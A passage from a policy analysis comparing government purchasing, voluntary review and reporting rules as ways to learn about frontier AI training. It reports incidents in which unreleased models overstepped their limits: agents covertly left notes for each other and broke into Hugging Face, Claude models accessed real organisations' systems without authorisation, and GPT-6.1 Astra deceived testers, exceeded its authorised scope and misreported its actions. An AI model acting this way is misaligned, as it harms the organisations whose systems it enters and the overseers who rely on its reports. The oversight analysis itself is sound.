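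Unlike the reported August framework, the accord covers training. An auditor who did this job properly might learn how a model behaved halfway through training and whether the company had noticed. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to share the findings with the government. Officials would have to ask the company for them, and the company could refuse.

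The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board obtained the auditors' reports, the government would have a regular source of information about training.

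### Links between the review and federal purchases

A company might agree to a review to protect its government contracts, but the evidence for this is thin. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The phrase could refer to contracts, export controls or future regulation. Conner suggests that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's treatment when it signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon and when it limited the release of GPT-5.6. This inference about OpenAI's motives is reasonable, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

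The dates suggest that contracts are not the main reason developers agree to review. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing almost a year before the Pentagon awards of 2025. Anthropic also attended the August briefing and signed the September accord after the Pentagon and GSA had dropped its products. It may hope to win that business back, but it had little left to protect. Fear of losing the whole market is probably a much stronger motive, because federal sales are a small part of the leading developers' revenue, whereas the June export controls cut off all of Anthropic's customers from its best models.

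The agencies that test models overlap with those that buy them. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, checks the security of models on GenAI.mil and has reportedly used Mythos. The NSA's director now decides which models the review covers. CAISI, by contrast, tests models but does not buy them for other agencies. The order does not name a role for GSA.

This overlap helps because NSA staff who have tested a model can tell their colleagues what to watch for when the Pentagon installs it. But the Pentagon also wants new models within 30 days of release, so part of the department has a reason to hope that the tests find nothing serious. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies will assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. Some evaluators may therefore see a use for an ability that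 alarms others.

In May the White House's cyber office discussed requiring the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments could deploy them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Developers would have had to accept testing to sell to any level of government. The June order contains no such requirement, but it tells officials to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get access to covered frontier models "where appropriate". A developer that takes part in the review might gain customers this way. Nolan reports that smaller developers worry buyers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

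No published account names a company that lost federal business because it refused a review. Anthropic lost its federal business over the Pentagon's conditions of use, three months before Trump signed the order. It also lost sales because of the export controls, but no public evidence shows that the government imposed them because Anthropic had turned down a test. Other developers may still act on the idea that refusing a review would lose them contracts, though this is an inference from how the administration treated Anthropic in a different dispute.

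### What officials can learn from the review

The review's main advantage over a purchase is that it gives officials the model earlier. In the earlier example, a developer trains a model from September to January and releases it in April. If trusted partners received it in mid-March, a month before the public, federal evaluators could have it from mid-February, three months before the Pentagon's deployment target would bring it to ordinary staff. If the developer skipped the trusted partners, the evaluators would start in mid-March. Either date is far later than officials would have received the notice that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

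Evaluators can learn a lot in that time about what the model can do, especially if the developer removes its safeguards. But the order's tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general. Neither arrangement is designed to measure how often a model misreads a benefits claim or misleads an officer who relies on it, so agencies still have to test for such failures themselves.

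The order lets developers ask about models "under development", which could include a model halfway through its training run. But requesting models close to release gave up most of the opportunity to learn about them earlier in development. The Congressional Research Service thinks companies that take part may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". But the order doesn't require them to answer, and neither the order nor the reported framework includes questions about how much computing power a training run used or what the company is training next.

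Officials may learn more about the security of weights from work under a separate document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this work could include joint testing and technical support, which would show officials some of a developer's weaknesses. The Service also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

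Officials learn even less from the review about internal use. Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's staff. If he is right, the logs could show who at the company was using an unreleased model, though probably not what they had done with it in the months before. But the phrase could also refer to government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders who might leak or steal a model.

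A review that begins 30 days before release doesn't cover the months in which a developer's staff are already running the model. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, Nolan reports, when agents struggling with security tasks during an evaluation began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. The August framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly when they involve unreleased models, according to Axios, although a company could still tell officials in private.

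## What a regulator of training can demand that a customer cannot

OpenAI could choose whether to tell officials about an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face. The Pentagon's published contract terms gave it no right to be told, and the voluntary reviewers had no such right either. A regulator of training would have that right if the law let it ask about incidents. The Commerce Department had roughly this kind of power for almost 15 months under Executive Order 14110, so the order and the rule Commerce proposed under it are the best American comparison for the purchases of 2025 and 2026.

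### Whom officials can question, about what, and when

A customer can question only its suppliers. Of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, only a few train frontier models, whereas Commerce thought in 2024 that as many as 15 companies might exceed its reporting thresholds. A developer that trained a huge model purely for its own researchers would have had to report under the executive order, but would never appear in purchasing records. Neither regulators nor purchasing officials can do much about a developer in China, because it won't answer an American subpoena and probably can't sell to the Pentagon.

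A supplier expects questions about its product, so if a contracting officer asked OpenAI how many chips it had ordered for next year, the company could reasonably reply that this had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The executive order covered large computing clusters separately from any product. But Commerce relied on a law about national defence, so it would have struggled to justify asking how often a model misreads benefits claims, which GSA can test at any time.

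The regulator hears about a model much earlier than the customer does. Under the proposed rule, Commerce could have learned of a model about a year before its release, while most Pentagon staff get it about a month after release, if the department meets its target. After release the customer has the advantage, because its staff use the model every day and find failures missing from developers' reports.

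### Whether a developer must answer, and what a false answer costs

A company that signs an agreement to brief officials is legally bound to do so, and the government can withhold payment or end the agreement if it doesn't. But a company can refuse to sign, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon demanded terms allowing "any lawful use". It can't refuse a statute in the same way. Anyone who wilfully refuses a demand under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the order, risks a fine or up to a year in prison.

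Customers can check claims about a finished product by running it, but they can't check claims about training this way, and it is unclear how far Congress's auditors could examine a developer's training records. Commerce could have compared developers' reports with those required from owners of large clusters. If a developer failed to mention a training run, the cloud company's report might have revealed a new cluster big enough for one. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this sort of independent checking, citing the regulation of consumer products and energy as precedents.

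Lying to federal officials about something material can bring up to five years in prison, whether the liar is a supplier or a regulated company. The False Claims Act also makes a supplier civilly liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, if it knowingly or recklessly submits a false claim for federal money or supports a claim with a false record. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

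Suppose a contract required a developer to report its worst test results for its next model, and the developer left out the worst one before sending its invoice. An engineer who had run the test could sue the company and seek a reward, even if no official suspected anything. An ordinary reporting law gives employees no such reward unless Congress includes one.

The Act would be weaker under the contracts the government has actually signed. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. A developer could argue that the Pentagon mainly wanted its models and would have paid for them even without an accurate forecast. The sums are also small. Three times the $2 million the Pentagon first committed to OpenAI is $6 million, and three times a $1 fee is $3, before penalties. And a company that says nothing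 about a subject the contract doesn't mention has normally made no false claim.

### What officials gain by asking, and who can read the rules

The Pentagon's AI strategy rewards officials for deploying models quickly. An official who asks a supplier awkward questions about training may delay the deployment and gets little credit for the answers. A regulator has no model to deploy, but its staff have other bad incentives. They take the blame if a dangerous model gets past them and rarely get any for delaying a harmless one, so they may demand more than they need. They may also come to sympathise with the companies they deal with every week, or hope to work for them.

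A government that buys AI from the companies it regulates has a further conflict of interest. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a government depends on these companies for its own operations, and sometimes for investment and taxes. The Commerce Department, which would have enforced the reporting rule, also has the job of promoting American business.

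Commerce published its proposed rule and asked for comments, so developers and the public could read the questions in advance, although the answers would have stayed confidential. Purchasing rules vary more in how public they are. GSA published each draft of its AI clause. Only parts of the Pentagon's agreements became public, through a lawsuit, and the White House hadn't published its framework for voluntary review by mid-October.

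The table compares what each arrangement gives officials on the six questions. The last column combines the executive order with the proposed quarterly rule, which never took effect.

| Question | Purchasing | Voluntary review | Reporting under Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the released model do? | A lot about the agency's own tasks | A lot about dangerous abilities, sometimes with safeguards removed | Results of red-team tests |
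| How does it fail? | A lot, if staff notice and report failures | Little outside national security | Only what red-team tests found |
| What is coming next? | Briefings and forecasts with no set content | Models that are nearly ready for release | Training planned for the next six months |
| What are developers training now, and with how much computing power? | Nothing required in the published terms | Nothing required | Every run above the threshold |
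| How well do they protect the weights? | Security of the government's own installation | What developers share in joint security work | Physical and computer security, and who holds the weights |
| How do they use unreleased models themselves? | Nothing required in the published terms | Possibly access logs during the review | Not on the list, though Commerce could have asked |

### Who had a right to know about GPT-6.1 Astra

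According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the new model would have appeared in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and handled more complex tasks with less human help.

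On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other testing whether it reported what it had done.

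Any agency planning to let AI agents work unsupervised would want those results. Ray doesn't report whether OpenAI had shared them with any government body. Any account of what each kind of official had a right to know is therefore an inference from the published terms, some of which the government has redacted.

Among customers, the Pentagon had the best claim to see the two evaluations. Its agreement with OpenAI calls for forecasts of the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models", a description that clearly fit GPT-6.1 Astra in early September. If OpenAI had held a forecasting exercise that month, an honest forecast would have mentioned any deception its staff had already found. But the published wording doesn't call for test results or set a date, so the Pentagon probably had no right to see the evaluations.

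Civilian agencies had an even weaker claim to information about the tests. Under GSA's clause, they get notice of harmful changes to a system they use and access to the system that replaces it. But the clause became mandatory for new contracts only on 19 October, and GPT-6.1 Astra never replaced another system. Most federal customers probably learned about the tests from the news.

Officials might have had access to the model itself through voluntary review. CAISI's agreement with OpenAI provides for access to major new models before release, and the review under Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days more. If OpenAI had planned to release the model on 15 October, without giving it to trusted partners first, reviewers could have received it on 15 September, 13 days before the cancellation. They might have noticed the deception themselves, though the order's tests measure a model's skill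 at cyberattacks, not whether it reports its own actions honestly. But OpenAI could also have waited for its own results and then sent the reviewers nothing. The order doesn't require a developer to explain why it abandoned a release.

If Commerce's proposed rule had been in force, and GPT-6.1 Astra came from a summer training run that exceeded the threshold, OpenAI would have had to list the run by 15 July, and perhaps by 15 April. Commerce could then have asked for the model's red-team results. It would have had an obvious reason to ask about deception, because the order's definition of a dual-use model included models that could evade human control through deception.

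OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model, and the model's name suggests it may have been a further-trained version of GPT-6 Astra. If so, the duty to report it might have depended on whether Commerce counted the extra training separately or added it to the original run.

The regulator's timetable was also slow for a case like this. If Commerce had sent its questions on 1 August, OpenAI's answers would have been due on 31 August, possibly before the decisive tests. The next quarterly notice was due on 15 October, 17 days after the *Journal*'s story. Commerce would probably have known for months that the model was coming, but might still have learned of its failure from a newspaper. To avoid that, a regulator would need developers to report serious test failures within days.

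California already has some of these powers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how the state is implementing its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, a year after it passed. The law applies to large developers whether or not they sell to any government. They must publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and regularly send that office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

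If OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6.1 Astra and the company had assessed that risk, such a summary may have covered the model. OpenAI probably didn't have to file an incident report, because the law excludes deception that a model shows only in a test designed to provoke it. Federal officials would have seen a summary only if California or OpenAI had shared it.

Cancelling the release didn't necessarily end the model's use inside OpenAI. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or after release. A customer has no product through which to observe safety inside the company.

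### What it took to study internal use at Anthropic

A recent investigation at Anthropic suggests how much access an outsider needs to understand a developer's internal use of its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let its staff use the company's models free of charge, mostly for analysing data.

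*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a review in which researchers interviewed about 15 employees and studied test scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing data and employee surveys. METR called this access unprecedented. The researchers also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An official with these files could have answered most of the third, fourth and sixth questions for one company.

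METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On METR's main measure, an index that combines many test scores into one number, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but they were very unsure.

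Officials who had tested only Anthropic's public models could have missed much of this. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone are consistent with progress that jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe. An agency that tested every Claude model on its release date might therefore still have misjudged how quickly Claude would improve.

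Anthropic could redact any non-public information before METR published its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. According to Lorica, METR's staff also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

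Their access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, the company called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. The private version also had a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. But the company added there that a total above two "seems plausible", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

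The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would have learned more from "roughly two". The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample.

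A customer mostly relies on what a developer publishes about its internal use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That is more than many companies would share, but code volume is a poor measure of research progress, and Anthropic chose which figure to give.

A regulator could require the unredacted data. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions applies to publication but not to a confidential report to officials, which wouldn't normally reach other developers. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which a committee could do without a new law.

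The work needn't take many people. METR's investigation took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating it twice a year at six developers would take about 330, or roughly seven full-time specialists. Recruiting seven qualified people at government salaries might be harder than funding their positions.

### The argument over "regulation by contract"

The government can already write some of these demands into its purchases, but Tillipman thinks contracts are a poor substitute for law and calls the current approach, "regulation by contract", "profoundly inadequate". In this view, agreements between officials and individual companies increasingly set the rules for military AI. These agreements bind only the parties that sign them, and are less durable than a statute because those parties can change them at any time. The parties also negotiate in private, so neither Congress nor the public gets to debate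 the terms.

Tillipman's example is OpenAI's limit on domestic surveillance. The company and the Pentagon strengthened it in March 2026 because of a public backlash, without any formal legal or governance review, and Sam Altman announced the new wording in a social media post. The change took only a weekend, and the two parties could weaken the limit just as quickly, perhaps without announcing it.

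It is also uncertain whether a developer can enforce its limits on how the government uses a model. Under an ordinary federal contract, the government can order changes or end the contract whenever it chooses. A company that objects must usually keep working and claim money later. The law that governs those disputes does not cover "other transaction" agreements, so the parties to them have only the remedies they negotiated. If the military gets a model through another contractor, such as Palantir, the developer's own agreement may not even govern how the military uses it. Tillipman argues that, in practice, the limits last only as long as the company keeps technical control of the model.

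Tillipman writes about limits on how the government uses AI, but the argument also applies to information about training. A contractual duty to brief officials binds only one supplier, the public may see it only with redactions, and it can end when the contract comes up for renewal. If the supplier breaks it, the government can punish the company by ending the contract, but that would end the briefings too.

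Axios' *AI policy's new power center* warns that a contract-by-contract approach could leave AI companies unsure how to work with the government. It also cites Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who argues that an administration opposed to regulating AI has intervened heavily through trade restrictions, immigration controls and stakes in private firms.

The first argument for using contracts is speed. GSA's AI clause went from first draft to mandatory use in just over seven months. Commerce's reporting rule was still a proposal when the order behind it ended. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in Congress, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If models are improving as quickly as METR estimates, a modest duty that starts next month could be worth more than a thorough one that starts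 in 2029.

A company that has signed a contract also can't easily argue that the government had no authority to impose its terms. Companies can more easily make that argument against regulations, especially those based on a 1950 law about defence production. Under a contract, the government can refuse to pay for a late report, and the False Claims Act gives the company's employees a reason to expose a dishonest one.

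Contracts can be much more specific than laws. The Pentagon can ask how a model handles ship maintenance records and change the question when the work changes. A law for a whole industry needs a general threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations. Bommasani and colleagues concede that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary". Officials who install and test models every week also learn which questions to ask, while a new regulator might spend its first year reading reports about products its staff have never used.

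A large customer can influence companies well beyond its own contracts. Axios says the Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and that its requirements can become de facto rules outside military systems. Anthropic's lawyer told a court that at least 100 customers, including drug companies and financial technology firms, asked to pause or cancel contracts with the company after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. If GSA made every AI supplier prove that it protected its model weights properly, banks and hospitals might start asking for the same proof.

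These advantages are strongest for rules about the product. Other customers copy a government requirement when it helps them, and a bank cares about the security of the model it uses but has little interest in what the developer is training next. Those 100 customers were also reacting to a political dispute, so their example shows the Pentagon's influence more than the spread of a standard. Officials learn about training through a contract only if they ask, and they don't appear to have asked in 2025.

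Contracts may still be a useful step toward a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making developers accountable in three stages. A company first publishes who can stop a project, then signs a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop it, and finally a law makes the arrangement permanent. They note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the institutions being supervised, before statutes made it binding. Their contract would give outsiders much more power than any published federal purchase, which at most lets officials stop using a model themselves.

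### What a regulator would still depend on

A regulator with strong legal powers would still get much of its information from the companies, and sometimes the companies don't have it. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised network traffic from the Hugging Face incident in May 2026 but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

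If a regulator had asked both companies in June about break-ins by their models, either could honestly have reported none. The regulator would have had to know what to look for and make the companies search their records for it. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, so even a regulator that received every test result might not know which ones to worry about.

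Regulators, like the Pentagon and any office that tests models, also compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Moving people between regulators and these offices may help. Someone who has spent a year finding out why a model fails on military networks would know what to look for in a developer's training records.

### Proposals that would reach further

The Pentagon and GSA could write reporting duties into their next contracts without waiting for Congress. A useful clause would require notice of any training run above a stated amount of computing power, a report within days when an unreleased model fails a serious safety test, and regular reports on how the company's staff use unreleased models. The best time to ask is before they award a large production contract, when the developer has the most to gain. The clause would cover training, but only at companies that want the contract.

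Congress has also used defence authorisation acts, the annual laws that set Pentagon policy. The act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, directs the department to develop physical and computer security standards for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and to write them into its contracting rules. It also sets up a team to assess AI models and a steering committee to study where the technology is heading, including progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). These measures should help officials protect weights and anticipate advances in AI. But the security rules bind only the Pentagon's suppliers, and the committee has to forecast AI progress without the power to make developers report their training runs.

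In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force, SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors with employee-like access could study training and internal use, but officials would see the results only if the companies agreed or a law required it.

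In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute objects that voluntary transparency can "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition wants binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. It accuses the companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

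Three proposals in Congress would partly meet these demands. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described the July version, H.R. 9925, as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the companies.

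The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the developer's own staff could use them. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve or what resources go into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

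| Proposal | Does it reach training? | Does it reach developers that sell nothing to the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties in contracts | Yes, if the developer agrees to them | No |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Only the security of models that the Pentagon acquires | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Less directly, through outside evaluations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Mainly at the point of release | Yes |
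| SAFE AI Act | Yes, including internal use and the pace of development | Yes |

GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difference between the last two. Under the MONITOR Act, OpenAI would have had to seek approval to release the model. If it had dropped the release before applying, the regulator might never have received the test results. Under the SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators would have tested the model before OpenAI's staff began using it, so they would probably have known about the deception before the *Journal* did. This assumes that the evaluators tested for deception and that the government had hired enough of them.

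Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. All three will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would then take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice its old pace, it would make about as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in three years. In the meantime, the Pentagon could get some information about training by putting a reporting clause in its next contracts, at least from developers that still want to sell to it.
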